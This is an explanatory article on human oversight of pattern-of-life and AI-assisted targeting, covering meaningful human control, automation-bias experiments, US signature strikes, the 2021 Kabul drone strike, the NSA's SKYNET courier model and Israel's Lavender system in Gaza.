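# Human oversight of pattern-of-life and AI-assisted targeting: signature strikes, SKYNET and Lavender

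## Meaningful human control and automation bias

Human oversight of targeting means that people check a target before an armed force attacks. Over the past two decades, armies and intelligence agencies have increasingly chosen whom to attack by pattern-of-life analysis, which infers who someone is, or what they are doing, from their observed movements, contacts and routines. Human analysts did this for US signature strikes, which were attacks on people whose identities were unknown but whose behaviour matched features associated with militants. The US National Security Agency's SKYNET programme and Israel's Lavender system, used in Gaza, used machine learning for part of this inference. A person normally approves each target before an attack, but the approval doesn't affect the outcome if the reviewer never tests the recommendation.

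### From intelligence to attack

Armed forces go through several steps between receiving intelligence and attacking, though they name and divide these steps differently. First, someone nominates a target by proposing a person or building based on intercepted calls, phone locations, drone video or an informant's report. Analysts then verify the nomination by checking the person's identity, whether the law permits an attack, and who else is likely to be nearby. A commander, often advised by a lawyer, approves or refuses the strike. If the commander approves, the crew carries out the strike but can still break it off if civilians come into view.

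International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, includes duties to distinguish civilians from fighters and to verify targets. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions refers to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Anna Rosalie Greipl's *Deciding with AI Systems* (Lieber Institute, 2025) counts this wording among the few places where the law evidently assumes a human decision-maker.

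A decision-support system is software that recommends or ranks targets and leaves the decision to attack to a person. It is typically used at the nomination stage, and sometimes at verification too. A lethal autonomous weapon system, once activated, can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by a human operator, though states still dispute the exact wording of the definition. *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) notes that users of a decision-support system have, by design, the power to accept, revise or reject its advice. They may not be able to exercise that power under working conditions, so the paper argues that decision support raises control problems as urgent as those of autonomous weapons.

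Armies want these systems largely for speed. The Maven Smart System uses computer vision and data integration to help identify targets. With it, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps needed only twenty people to match the performance of a targeting cell that had more than two thousand support staff in the Iraq war, according to *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026). If verification does not speed up as much as nomination, proposals pile up for the people who must check them.

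### Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" came out of a dispute over British policy. A 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note called it "only a small technical step" to let an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensor data, and judged that this could be entirely legal. In March 2013, however, a defence minister told Parliament that the operation of weapons would always remain under human control. *Killer Robots* (2013), a paper by Article 36, a British NGO that works on weapons law, argued that somebody always sets some parameters of a mission, so promising "human control" excludes very little. It called for meaningful human control over individual attacks, with three minimum requirements. The operator and planners must have adequate information about the target area, why the system suggested the target, and the weapon's likely effects. A person must take a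 positive action to start the attack. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for what follows. Article 36 (2015) wrote that control has to be more than "a person pressing a button when instructed by a computer".

Speakers soon began to leave "over individual attacks" out of the phrase "meaningful human control over individual attacks". *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, noted that the shorter phrase could refer to weapon systems, their critical functions or single attacks. The difference matters greatly for pattern-of-life targeting, because a commander can control a system quite firmly by deciding what score makes someone a target, while nobody judges the case of any particular person on the list.

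In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) use theories of moral responsibility to derive two necessary conditions for meaningful control, tracking and tracing.

Tracking requires the whole system, people and machines together, to respond to the relevant facts and to the relevant moral reasons of the humans behind it. To pass this counterfactual test, the system must be able to detect whether children are present at the target and act differently if they are. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate failure with an image classifier that separated wolves from huskies almost perfectly but was later found to be relying on snow in the background. Software that scores people on habits that militants share with travelling salesmen would fail in the same way, and its test results might not reveal it.

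Tracing requires that an outcome can be followed back to at least one person in the chain of design and operation. A drunk driver may be unable to steer at the moment of the crash and still be responsible, because he decided to drink. In the same way, responsibility for a wrongful strike might lie less with the analyst who approved it than with the officer who set the pace of work, or with designers who misunderstood their own product. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven warn that if nobody in the chain had enough knowledge and opportunity to act otherwise, blaming someone would be unfair and hard to sustain in court. This leaves an accountability gap, in which no person can be, or is, held responsible for a wrongful killing.

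These conditions apply to a system as a whole. A system may meet them while serving bad ends, and it need not track the reasons of the person at the screen if it tracks those of other relevant people, such as designers or policy-makers. Amoroso and colleagues set out more specific requirements for reviewers, who must be able to judge whether the system's inferences are true, form a considered view of its recommendation, estimate the real effects of acting on it, and filter out bad advice.

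In its fuller sense, meaningful human control requires that a person have the information, time and authority to judge and stop a use of force, not just approve it. A reviewer who sees only the score and the data behind it can confirm that the software ran but hardly that it was right, so reviewers need evidence from outside the system and enough time to read it. They also need to know how the system errs and about whom, because an average accuracy figure doesn't show which cases deserve suspicion. Finally, they need the authority to refuse approval without first having to prove the machine wrong.

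In *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, Kahn (2025) questions whether more human involvement makes weapons safer. Kahn cites the US Navy's instructions to F/A-18 pilots, who keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch because the flight computer does better without their input. The pilot watches and remains responsible. Kahn concludes that placing a human in front of a machine can create a false sense of security. Article 36 made the same complaint but wanted a treaty, while Kahn looks to testing, training and doctrine.

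### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output, or the absence of a warning, without enough independent checking. It leads to errors of omission, in which people miss something because the machine did not flag it. For example, an analyst might overlook a family in a house because no warning appeared. It also leads to errors of commission, in which people follow a wrong recommendation despite contradictory information, as when an analyst approves a nomination even though the file shows that the phone changed hands.

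Experiments with pilots had already shown automation bias. In 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published a study comparing people who did the same tasks with and without a computer aid. Eighty students each spent a little over an hour on a basic flight simulator, steering with a joystick while they watched a map and gauges and pressed buttons in response to events. Half also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The experimenters told this group that the aid could be wrong but that the other instruments were always accurate. Out of a hundred events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a false instruction on six more.

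According to *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on the research, students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six false instructions, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) takes the corresponding rates from the published paper: 41% of events missed with the aid and 3% without it (omissions), and 65% of false instructions followed with the aid (commissions).

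The students relied on the aid even though they underestimated its reliability. It announced 94% of events, but they put the figure at about 81%. Those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds. Overall, students with the aid responded correctly to about 89% of events, compared with 84% for those without it. Anyone who measured only average performance would have had good reason to recommend the aid, but would have missed the damage in the dozen events where it failed.

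Skitka's follow-up tested several remedies on 144 students. Adding a second crew member made no difference to either kind of error, and neither did telling participants they must verify every directive or displaying the word "Verify" beside each one on the screen. Training that explained the two errors and how to avoid them reduced commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six but did not change omission errors. A second signature on a target list may therefore add less protection than it appears to.

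*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn 2023, published in a journal in 2024) examines automation bias in a military task, using a sample of 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Each respondent saw ten pictures of aircraft, for seven or ten seconds each, and decided whether each plane belonged to their own country or to an adversary. In most rounds they then received advice from either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, which the researchers had randomly made right or wrong, and could change their answer. They did so 23% of the time. When the advice came from the AI, the estimated probability of switching was 20% among people with the least background in AI, 25% among those with some, and 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this pattern as overconfidence among beginners. However, the measure counts every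 switch, including switches to the right answer, so it reflects reliance on the AI more directly than error.

They also assumed that the public would do this task much as military personnel would. The later study by Kahn and colleagues gives reason to doubt this. In 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the earlier sample who had been to university and were no older than 25. In the easier rounds, where respondents could check the picture against a guide, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all trials and the public in 9.0%. In trials where the advice was wrong, the rates were 8.3% and 18.2% after adjusting for age, sex, skill at the task and attitudes to AI. Cadets also paid more attention to whether an adviser had been extensively tested. Kahn and colleagues suspect that training explains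 the gap but say they cannot prove it. The cadets were volunteers from one course, and were surveyed after three more years of public exposure to AI.

The same experiment also found frequent cases of the opposite failing, algorithm aversion, in which people reject a machine's advice in favour of their own judgement even when there is evidence that the machine would do better. Cadets turned down correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%, so whatever protected the cadets from bad advice did not make them more willing to take good advice. Some participants may have been sure of their first answer, and the design does not separate this confidence from distrust of the AI. As an example of aversion with fatal results, Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, the American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had identified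 the plane correctly, but the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it.

The experiments show that people will follow a machine against evidence in plain view, even after a warning, but their percentages are a poor guide to how often this happens in a real targeting cell. Respondents in the aircraft studies formed their own view before receiving the advice, whereas an analyst reviewing a machine-made list sees the machine's answer first. Amoroso and colleagues expect later judgements to stay anchored to that answer. The advice in the experiments was also wrong far more often than an army would knowingly tolerate. Earlier research cited by Kahn and colleagues found more automation bias with consistently accurate aids than with aids of varying accuracy, so a mostly reliable system may be harder to supervise than a bad one. Checking the advice is also harder in targeting. An aircraft can be identified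 by its wing shape in seconds, but it may take days to establish whether a stranger belongs to an armed group, and the reviewer may never learn the answer.

Real analysts also have training, colleagues and more at stake than survey respondents do, which could make them less prone to automation bias. But the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) found that experts as well as novices become complacent, paying less attention to a machine that usually works, and that simple practice does not overcome this. The aircraft experiments tested only commission errors, so they cannot show how often trained people miss what a system fails to flag.

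### Three causes of rubber-stamping

Rubber-stamping is formal human approval that almost never changes the outcome because the reviewer does not test the recommendation. A high approval rate does not prove rubber-stamping, since careful reviewers would also approve most recommendations from an accurate system. Rubber-stamping can have causes other than automation bias, although public debate often treats the two as the same.

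The experiments study one cause, misplaced trust in the machine. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) distinguishes weak automation bias, in which the operator never consults the contrary evidence, from strong automation bias, in which the operator has seen that evidence and defers to the machine anyway. The weak form looks like negligence. The paper's example from war is the US Patriot missile system, which shot down a British and an American aircraft in 2003, killing three airmen. The operators had noticed faulty displays but still went along with the system's threat classification. The remedies for this kind of trust are training and design. Jovchevski and colleagues propose tools that add friction by prompting the operator to reflect or by raising reasons to doubt a recommendation. Skitka's results suggest that the friction must have some content,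 since a bare reminder to verify had no effect.

A reviewer may also doubt a nomination but lack the time or information to check it. Amoroso and colleagues distinguish unavoidable time pressure, as when a nuclear missile would land within thirty minutes, from pressure that superiors create by making people work at the machine's pace. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that errors made without time to verify are not automation bias, and apply this to the reports that Lavender's reviewers spent only seconds on each name. Training in critical thinking does little for a reviewer who has only a name and twenty seconds to judge it. That reviewer needs fewer nominations per shift, more colleagues, or access to the underlying evidence. Greipl cautions that giving reviewers more time is unlikely to be enough on its own, because a reviewer who shares the assumptions built into the system can still miss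 the mistake.

The remaining cause is an order or an incentive not to check. If standing procedures require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, Kahn and colleagues observe, the fault lies with the upper levels of the organisation and not with the operator's psychology. Incentives can have the same effect without a written order. Amoroso and colleagues describe how an analyst who overrides the system takes the blame if the override goes wrong, while one who approves a bad recommendation can blame the software. Where superiors also judge staff by the number of targets they produce, rejecting a recommendation hurts the analyst's evaluation as well. More time or a better interface would not change such a reviewer's decisions. Only commanders can remove this cause, by withdrawing the instruction, changing how they judge staff, and answering for the approvals that their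 rules produced.

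## Signature strikes and SKYNET: targeting people by their patterns of behaviour

### How signature strikes worked

US drone strikes on suspected militants took two forms. In a personality strike, analysts identified a particular person, usually a leader, before the crew fired. In a signature strike, they matched behaviour to a pattern, the "signature", and did not need the person's name. Serle (2018) writes in *A battle for transparency* that analysts worked from intelligence gathered over many days or weeks.

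The practice dates from early 2008, when the Bush administration relaxed its rules for Pakistan's tribal areas. Operators could now attack a convoy without confirming who was inside if it looked like one carrying fugitive al-Qaeda or Taliban leaders and they judged the risk to civilians to be low. According to Currier's *The Drone War Doctrine We Still Know Nothing About*, strikes in Pakistan rose to about 120 in 2010, and press reports citing unnamed officials indicated that most were signature strikes. The government did not publish its list of signatures. ProPublica's *How Does the U.S. Mark Unidentified Men in Pakistan and Yemen* collected those that officials had described to reporters, ranging from people assembling a car bomb to armed men getting into pickup trucks and heading for the Afghan border. Cameron Munter, a former ambassador to Pakistan, said the definition was "a male between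 the ages of 20 and 40".

In 2012 the United States reportedly extended signature strikes to Yemen under stricter rules. Officials said the strikes required signs of an al-Qaeda leader's presence or of a plot against Americans, though some experts thought strikes there had also hit local militants. By 2023 the United States had largely phased out signature strikes, according to *Managing the Terrorism Threat with Drones* (2023).

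President Obama learned of the practice in his first week in office, after a missile meant for a Taliban hideout hit a tribal elder's compound in Pakistan and killed the elder and four members of his family. In Daniel Klaidman's account for Newsweek, the CIA's deputy director told Obama that the agency could see many military-age men associated with terrorist activity but didn't always know who they were. "That's not good enough for me," Obama replied. He asked who made these decisions and where he could intervene. He let the strikes continue, but from then on only the CIA's director, or the deputy if the director was unavailable, could approve one.

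The new rule moved approval to a more senior person but gave that person no better evidence about the people being watched. A senior official could still stop a strike. In March 2009 the military proposed bombing a whole training area in Somalia because it expected a senior operative to be there but could not pinpoint him. Obama asked those present for their views and refused the strike after General James Cartwright objected to attacking a country that had not attacked the United States. Cartwright did not dispute that the people in the camp were militants, which is the judgement a signature strike depends on.

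### Heller's analysis and the defence of the practice

In *One Hell of a Killing Machine*, an article on signature strikes, the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller (2013) argues that even a valid claim of self-defence under the UN Charter does not settle whether a state may kill a particular person. The killing must also comply with IHL or, outside armed conflict, with human rights law.

Under Heller's test, the behaviour must be enough to make someone a lawful target, and the attacker must have enough evidence that it occurred. In a lecture reported by the UCLA International Institute (2013), he applied the test to several of the fourteen or more signatures then known. He considered it lawful to attack unknown people who were transporting weapons, but not people who were merely carrying a gun, since nearly all men in Yemen are armed. He considered it never lawful to attack men for being of military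 age in an area of known terrorist activity. He considered "facilitating" terrorism a lawful signature only on a narrow reading, which could cover a guide for an armed group or someone supplying ammunition during hostilities, but not a recruiter, a financier or a person who gave fighters food and lodging. An analyst who sees a truck stop at a house may therefore need to know whether it delivered ammunition or food.

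Evidence of that kind was scarce. Heller pointed out that confirming membership of an armed group requires tracking over time, intercepted communications and human sources. But signature strikes mostly hit low- and middle-level militants, who rarely justified that much investigation, and the most disputed strikes took place where the United States was unlikely to have intercepts or informants. Heller also concluded that human rights law would forbid most of the signature strikes that IHL allowed.

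The main legal defence of signature strikes is that soldiers have never needed to know their enemies' names. Jennifer Daskal, a former Justice Department lawyer quoted by Currier, said that a conventional army needs only reasonable grounds for believing that the target belongs to the enemy force, but that membership is much harder to determine when the enemy is clandestine. Heller agreed that some signature strikes were lawful, so the dispute is largely about how much evidence the attacker needs. He doubted that the United States required enough evidence to overcome the presumption that a person is a civilian. According to the Pentagon's Law of War Manual, as quoted in Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones*, customary law contains no such presumption.

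Signature strikes also had a military rationale. Michael Hayden, the CIA director whom Obama inherited, argued that attacking groups killed more militants and made the survivors afraid to gather, and so less able to plan and train. Another official said in 2011 that signature strikes had killed twice as many "wanted terrorists" as personality strikes. Heller repeats this figure in *New Article on the Legality of Signature Strikes* (Opinio Juris, 2012). If it is right, the signatures did pick out some important people. Judging how well they worked would also require knowing how many other people the same strikes killed, and who they were.

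### How the casualty count hid mistakes

In May 2012 the New York Times, citing unnamed officials, reported that the Obama administration in effect counted all military-age males in a strike zone as combatants unless there was "explicit intelligence posthumously proving them innocent" (quoted in ABC News, *President Obama's Difficult, Deadly Decisions on Counter-Terrorism in Spotlight*, 2012). Counterterrorism officials defended the method as simple logic, arguing that people in an area of known terrorist activity were probably involved in it. According to Airwars, others in government thought the method made the count of civilian deaths too low.

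If a strike kills two militants and four farmers, all men in their twenties, the reported rule counts all six as combatants unless someone later proves the farmers were innocent. The analysts would conclude that their signature worked, and the next group with the same habits would look like a safer target. The record would look much the same whether the true error rate was 10% or 70%. Mistakes would show up mainly when women or children died, although the signatures were most likely to misjudge men of fighting age. The rule also rested on the same assumption as the signature that Heller considered never lawful. If analysts targeted a man because of his age and location, the count treated those same facts as confirmation that he was a combatant.

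People outside the US government had to correct its errors. After an apparent signature strike in Pakistan in 2011, US officials said that they had killed about twenty militants. Pakistani officials said that the target was a meeting of tribesmen, and villagers gave the Associated Press evidence that 38 civilians had died. *Double Standards* (2021) reports that even the person who wrote a later US policy tightening the rules for strikes said that American figures undercount civilian casualties. In 2016 the White House published its own figures as totals covering several years and countries, so Serle and his colleagues at the Bureau of Investigative Journalism could not tell where their records differed from the government's.

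### The Kabul strike of August 2021

Secrecy makes it hard to trace how analysts reasoned in most signature strikes. The US military did explain a strike on a car in Kabul on 29 August 2021, after admitting that it had killed ten civilians. It classed the strike as self-defence against an imminent threat, but analysts had chosen the car because of its movements rather than the driver's identity, so their reasoning was similar to that behind a signature strike.

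Three days earlier, an attack at Kabul airport had killed 13 American service members and at least 170 Afghans. General Kenneth McKenzie, the regional commander, said in a briefing published by U.S. Central Command (2021) that his forces received more than 60 reports of imminent threats in the 36 hours before the strike. A recurring detail was that the attackers would use a white Toyota Corolla. His forces had as many as six drones watching a compound that analysts linked to ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of Islamic State.

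At 8:52 a.m. a white Corolla stopped there and its occupants collected a bag. The drones followed the car to a second compound, which housed the office of an aid organisation, Nutrition and Education International. Men unloaded bags and jugs there. At about that time, intelligence arrived that an ISIS-K cell leader was dropping off supplies. In the afternoon, men loaded the car with items that the analysts took for explosives. At 4:51 p.m. it backed into a courtyard about three kilometres from the airport. A man walked up to it, and the analysts took him for a co-conspirator. The missile struck two minutes later. It killed the driver, Zemari Ahmadi, along with two other men and seven children, the youngest aged two, according to the list of victims published by CIVIC, which works to protect civilians in conflict.

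Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, led the official review and interviewed 29 people, 22 of them directly involved. His public summary, *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021), attributes the strike to execution errors, communication breakdowns and confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret new evidence as support for existing beliefs. Each of the day's events had an innocent explanation, but the analysts had started from a suspect compound and a warning about a white Corolla, so eight hours of watching gave them more events to fit to their theory. McKenzie insisted that it was "not a rushed strike", but also said that there had been no time to develop an extended pattern of life. The analysts had watched the car's movements for one day and had no ordinary day to compare it with.

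They also missed evidence that should have stopped the attack. CBS News reported that video from two minutes before the launch showed a child in the compound, but nobody noticed at the time. Said recommended a review of how strike teams check for civilians and procedures to counter confirmation bias.

The Pentagon's investigator found no violation of the law of war and no criminal negligence by any individual, and he described the failure as an "aggregate process breakdown" involving many people, according to Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021). He recommended no disciplinary action and left the decision to commanders. In December 2021 the Pentagon announced that it would punish nobody, although McKenzie had told reporters that he was "fully responsible" for the strike.

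The military acknowledged possible civilian casualties within about six hours but defended the choice of target for more than two weeks. The error came to light in a capital city that reporters could visit, and most of the dead were children. If the missile had killed only the three men, in a remote valley, a rule like the one reported in 2012 would have counted them as combatants.

Analysts had made similar mistakes before. On his blog, Geographical Imaginations, the geographer Derek Gregory describes a 2010 attack in Uruzgan, Afghanistan, that killed at least 23 people. Over about three hours, a drone crew came to see three vehicles as a convoy, adolescents as "military-aged males" and prayer as a sign of the Taliban. That September, US-led forces tried to kill a Taliban official in Takhar province by following a phone. "We were not tracking the names," someone involved told the investigator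 Kate Clark, "we were targeting the telephones." The forces killed Zabet Amanullah, who was working on a parliamentary election campaign, and nine fellow campaign workers.

### SKYNET and its false alarms

The NSA's *SKYNET* (2012), a slide presentation leaked by Edward Snowden and made public in 2015, describes an attempt to do this kind of phone analysis across a whole country. The agency wanted to find couriers for al-Qaeda's senior leaders. It had metadata on about 55 million phone identifiers that had appeared in Pakistan and had not left Pakistan or Afghanistan. Metadata record when and where a phone is used and which other phones it contacts, but not what people say.

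For each identifier, the software calculated about 80 features of calling and travel behaviour. Known couriers connected to more cell towers than typical users, which suggested that they travelled more. The researchers first averaged the features of the known couriers and looked for phones close to that average. This worked badly, flagging between 20% and 43% of everyone else when they set the threshold to catch half of the couriers. They then tried a random forest, a machine-learning method that combines the votes of many decision trees.

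The researchers had records for only seven known couriers. For each courier in turn, they trained the model on the other six and a random sample of Pakistani phones, then checked whether it could find the one left out. They also tested it on 100,000 random identifiers, all of which they assumed belonged to innocent people. At a threshold that missed half of the couriers, the false alarm rate (the share of non-targets wrongly flagged) was 0.18%. It fell to 0.008% after the researchers added training examples from intelligence reports that contained the word "courier", keeping only phones with "interesting" travel patterns.

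Both rates are low, but they would apply to 55 million identifiers. The table assumes that each identifier stands for one person, that Pakistan had 100 real couriers (a number invented for illustration), and that the model would find half of them.

| False alarm rate | False alarms per 100,000 | False alarms among 55 million | Real couriers found | Share of flagged people who are couriers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
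| 0.18% | 180 | 99,000 | 50 | About 1 in 2,000 |
| 0.008% | 8 | 4,400 | 50 | About 1 in 90 |

The share is low because the base rate, the proportion of couriers in the population, is low. At the lower false-alarm rate, Pakistan would have needed 8,800 couriers for half of the flagged people to be couriers. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) describes the same difficulty in network security, where an analyst must examine every false alarm and even a small false-alarm rate produces a huge number of them.

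To find the one courier among 90 flagged people, a reviewer would need evidence from outside the phone's metadata, such as who carried the phone, why they travelled, what the calls were about or what an informant knew. Rechecking the travel pattern would not help, since all 90 people have a suspicious one. The new evidence would also have to be very accurate. Even a second, independent check that recognised every real courier and correctly cleared 99% of the innocent would leave 44 innocent people alongside the 50 couriers. At one working day per person, a single analyst would take about twenty years to check all 4,450 flagged people. The reviewer's superiors would also have to accept that a good reviewer rejects nearly every name.

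The error rates are uncertain. Patrick Ball, research director of the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, told SC Magazine that random forests are a good method but that the NSA's training data were insufficient and unrepresentative, and its validation inadequate. *NSA's Top-Secret SKYNET May Be Killing Thousands of Innocent Civilians With Drones* (The Hacker News, 2016) also quotes him pointing out that there are very few known terrorists with whom to train and test a model, and warning against using the same records for both. The NSA partly addressed this problem by holding out each courier in turn, but the slides do not make clear whether it also used separate sets of innocent phones for training and for measuring false alarms. If it did not, the published rates are probably too low. Seven couriers are also a very small sample, and if they worked for the same network, a held-out courier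 would be easier to find than one with no connection to the others. The assumption that random phones were innocent matters less, because with 100 couriers among 55 million identifiers, a sample of 100,000 would probably contain none.

The researchers also tested the model on all 55 million identifiers. Of the 500 that scored highest, 21 were already "tasked", meaning that the agency had selected them for surveillance. A random selection of 500 would be expected to include fewer than one. The slides present this as a sign of progress. It shows that the model picked out people the agency already suspected more often than chance would, but not that those suspicions were correct.

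The highest-scoring phone among those that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, an Al Jazeera journalist. The slide gives his employer and also lists him as a member of al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood, though he denied belonging to either. A reporter who travels to meet militants may well move and make calls like a courier. Outside information about his job could have exposed the mistake, but the agency's files also contained an accusation that seemed to confirm the score. A reviewer who relied on those files might have been more confident in approving him as a target.

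Some coverage went further than the evidence, such as Privacy International's *NSA SKYNET may have killed thousands of innocent people*, which takes its title from an Ars Technica article. Strikes in Pakistan had peaked two years before the slides, in which the results are described as preliminary, so this model cannot have selected most of the people killed there. No public document shows a SKYNET score leading directly to a strike. Just Security considers it more likely that metadata analysis was one of several sources for human analysts and commanders, and cites Martin Robbins of The Guardian, who questioned whether and how the scores affected targeting. A score could still do harm this way, because an analyst who knows a phone scored highly may interpret its owner's ordinary behaviour as suspicious, as the Kabul team did when watching the white Corolla.

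It is not publicly known how people reviewed SKYNET's results, including who checked the flagged phones, what other evidence they had and how many they rejected. The case shows a base-rate problem, but without those details it does not demonstrate automation bias.

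## Lavender: human approval at high volume

Leaked slides made SKYNET's error rates public but left its reviewers unknown. Officers who approved Lavender's output have described that work, although the software itself is secret. For *‘Lavender’*, Abraham (2024) interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers for +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner, Local Call. All six had served in the Gaza war that followed Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023 and had been directly involved in using AI to generate targets. They spoke anonymously, and the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reject much of what they said.

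### How Lavender marked people

In earlier wars, according to the officers, the army bombed people in their homes only if they were senior commanders. An officer first had to cross-check evidence of the man's rank, find his address and establish when he was there. After 7 October the army extended this practice to every member of Hamas's military wing, whatever his rank. The target list grew from a few dozen names to tens of thousands, and Israeli intelligence had not routinely tracked the junior men.

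Lavender learned the traits of known operatives of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, searched for those traits in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents, and gave almost everyone a rating from 1 to 100. Such a system might use features like belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months, or moving house often, according to a book by the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit. Anyone who scored above a threshold became a potential target. At its peak the system marked 37,000 people. One officer, whom Abraham calls B., spoke of killing "thousands", but the article doesn't give the number of marked people the army attacked.

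For about the first two weeks, Lavender was an auxiliary tool. Intelligence staff then checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found that the system had correctly identified affiliation with Hamas in 90% of cases. On that basis, the army gave sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists. Officers no longer had to ask why the software had marked someone or look at the raw intelligence.

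The only remaining check before the bombing of a suspected junior militant's house was to confirm that the target was male, which the reviewer often did by listening to a voice. The armed groups have no women in their ranks, so a woman's name pointed to an error. B. spent about 20 seconds on each target and felt he had "zero added value as a human". The check could reveal that a militant had given his phone to his wife, but not that he had given it to his son, his brother or a stranger. B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes were of the latter kind.

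An officer also had to consider how many civilians the strike would kill, but software produced that estimate too. The program took the number of people who had lived in a house before the war and reduced it by the share of the neighbourhood thought to have fled, so a house with ten residents in a half-empty district counted as holding five. Nobody watched the house to check. One officer recalled bombing a building without knowing that several families were hiding in it. Another tracking program, called "Where's Daddy?", alerted officers when a marked man came home, but hours could pass before the bomb fell. In one case the target was home at 8 p.m. and had moved elsewhere by the time the air force struck at 3 a.m.

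### What the numbers mean

Reviewing 37,000 people takes about 206 hours at 20 seconds each and 18,500 hours at half an hour each. A hundred analysts working eight-hour days could finish the longer review in just over three weeks. B. said he handled dozens of targets a day, and at 20 seconds each, sixty would have taken him twenty minutes. This suggests that the review was short more because of the rule about what to check than because of a lack of time, although B. had other work to do on each strike and may not have had time to spare.

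If 10% of the 37,000 were errors, Lavender wrongly marked 3,700 people. That 10% is the share of flagged people who should not have been on the list, whereas SKYNET's false alarm rate was the share of innocent people who were flagged. Across Gaza's population, 3,700 errors would be a false alarm rate of about 0.16%, close to the 0.18% in SKYNET's earlier test. Lavender's list would still contain far more correct names, because militants were far more common in Gaza than couriers were in Pakistan.

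The figure of 3,700 is uncertain. A sample of 300 names, for example, would leave a margin of about three percentage points either way, or between roughly 2,400 and 5,000 people. The checkers also tested for affiliation with Hamas, which ran Gaza's government as well as an armed force, so a clerk or a police officer may have counted as affiliated without belonging to its military wing. The article doesn't explain what evidence the checkers used. If they consulted the same phone records as the software, they could have repeated its mistakes.

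Moving the threshold changes the error rate as well as the length of the list. B. said that on days without enough high-scoring targets, "we attacked at a lower threshold". Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of the 20,000 highest-scoring people were errors, as were 30% of the next 17,000, who had weaker scores. The whole list would then contain 7,100 errors, or 19%, but the estimate from a sample drawn before the army lowered the threshold would still be 10%.

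Widening the definition of a militant can improve the measured accuracy of the list while making the list worse. Suppose a hundred people are marked and ten of them are errors, including four police officers or civil defence workers. If the army starts to count such workers as operatives, the error rate falls from 10% to 6%, although the same hundred people are on the list. B., one of Abraham's sources, said that the definition was at times broad enough to include police and civil defence staff. Another source, who had worked with Lavender's data science team, said that the training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, labelled as operatives. Software trained on those labels will also look for people who communicate like those employees, and many of those people will be ordinary civilians.

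The 10% error rate doesn't count the other people in a target's house. Two sources said that in the first weeks of the war the army permitted the killing of up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior operative. A strike on a correctly identified man could therefore kill more civilians than a strike on a wrongly identified man who lived alone.

The officers' accounts suggest that the army also learned little from its mistakes. In earlier wars, intelligence staff listened to relatives' phone calls after a strike to find out who had died. The officers said that the army dropped this step for junior targets to save time, so it often did not know whether it had killed the intended man. Ben Kimon (2026) reports in *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film* that the military denies having ignored the outcomes of strikes.

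### Pressure for more targets

The demand for more targets came before the sweeping approval of Lavender. About 48 hours into the war, the chief of staff told the Israeli cabinet that the bombing had hit 1,500 targets. According to a newspaper account repeated in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (Ben Daniel, 2026), the prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, asked why the number was not 5,000, and the chief of staff replied that the army had not approved that many. The army said it had attacked 15,000 targets by 10 November, after 35 days of war, more than twice as many as in the 51-day war of 2014. These totals include buildings as well as people, and Lavender produced only some of the targets.

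Officers lower down felt the same pressure. B. remembered being told, "Bring us more targets," and said, "They really shouted at us." Another source noticed one day that attacks had dropped and, on his own initiative, added about 1,200 people to the tracking system. He later thought this was a serious decision for someone of his rank. A reviewer who rejected names would have been working against his superiors' demands.

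On this account, much of the rubber-stamping was policy. Commanders adopted the lists wholesale, removed the duty to examine the evidence and left in place a check that could not detect the most common error. Trust also played a part. B. said that officers checked more carefully at first and stopped when they saw that Lavender was usually right, which is also how complacency develops in experiments. He also trusted a statistical method more than "a soldier who lost a friend two days ago". But a reviewer who has been told that one name in ten is wrong, and approves them all as instructed, knows that the machine makes mistakes. Another source said that even without knowing that the machine was right, "you know that statistically it's fine".

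The officers cite lack of time in their defence. One argued that a war leaves no time to build a case against every junior militant, so the army has to accept some mistakes and some civilian deaths. The people reviewing targets did lack time, but this was because the army had decided to pursue militants of every rank in their homes.

### The military's reply

The IDF told the Guardian in April 2024 that Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack". It said it used no AI system that identified militants or tried to predict whether someone was one. Its directives required analysts to examine each target independently, and commanders to weigh the expected civilian harm of each strike individually rather than by category.

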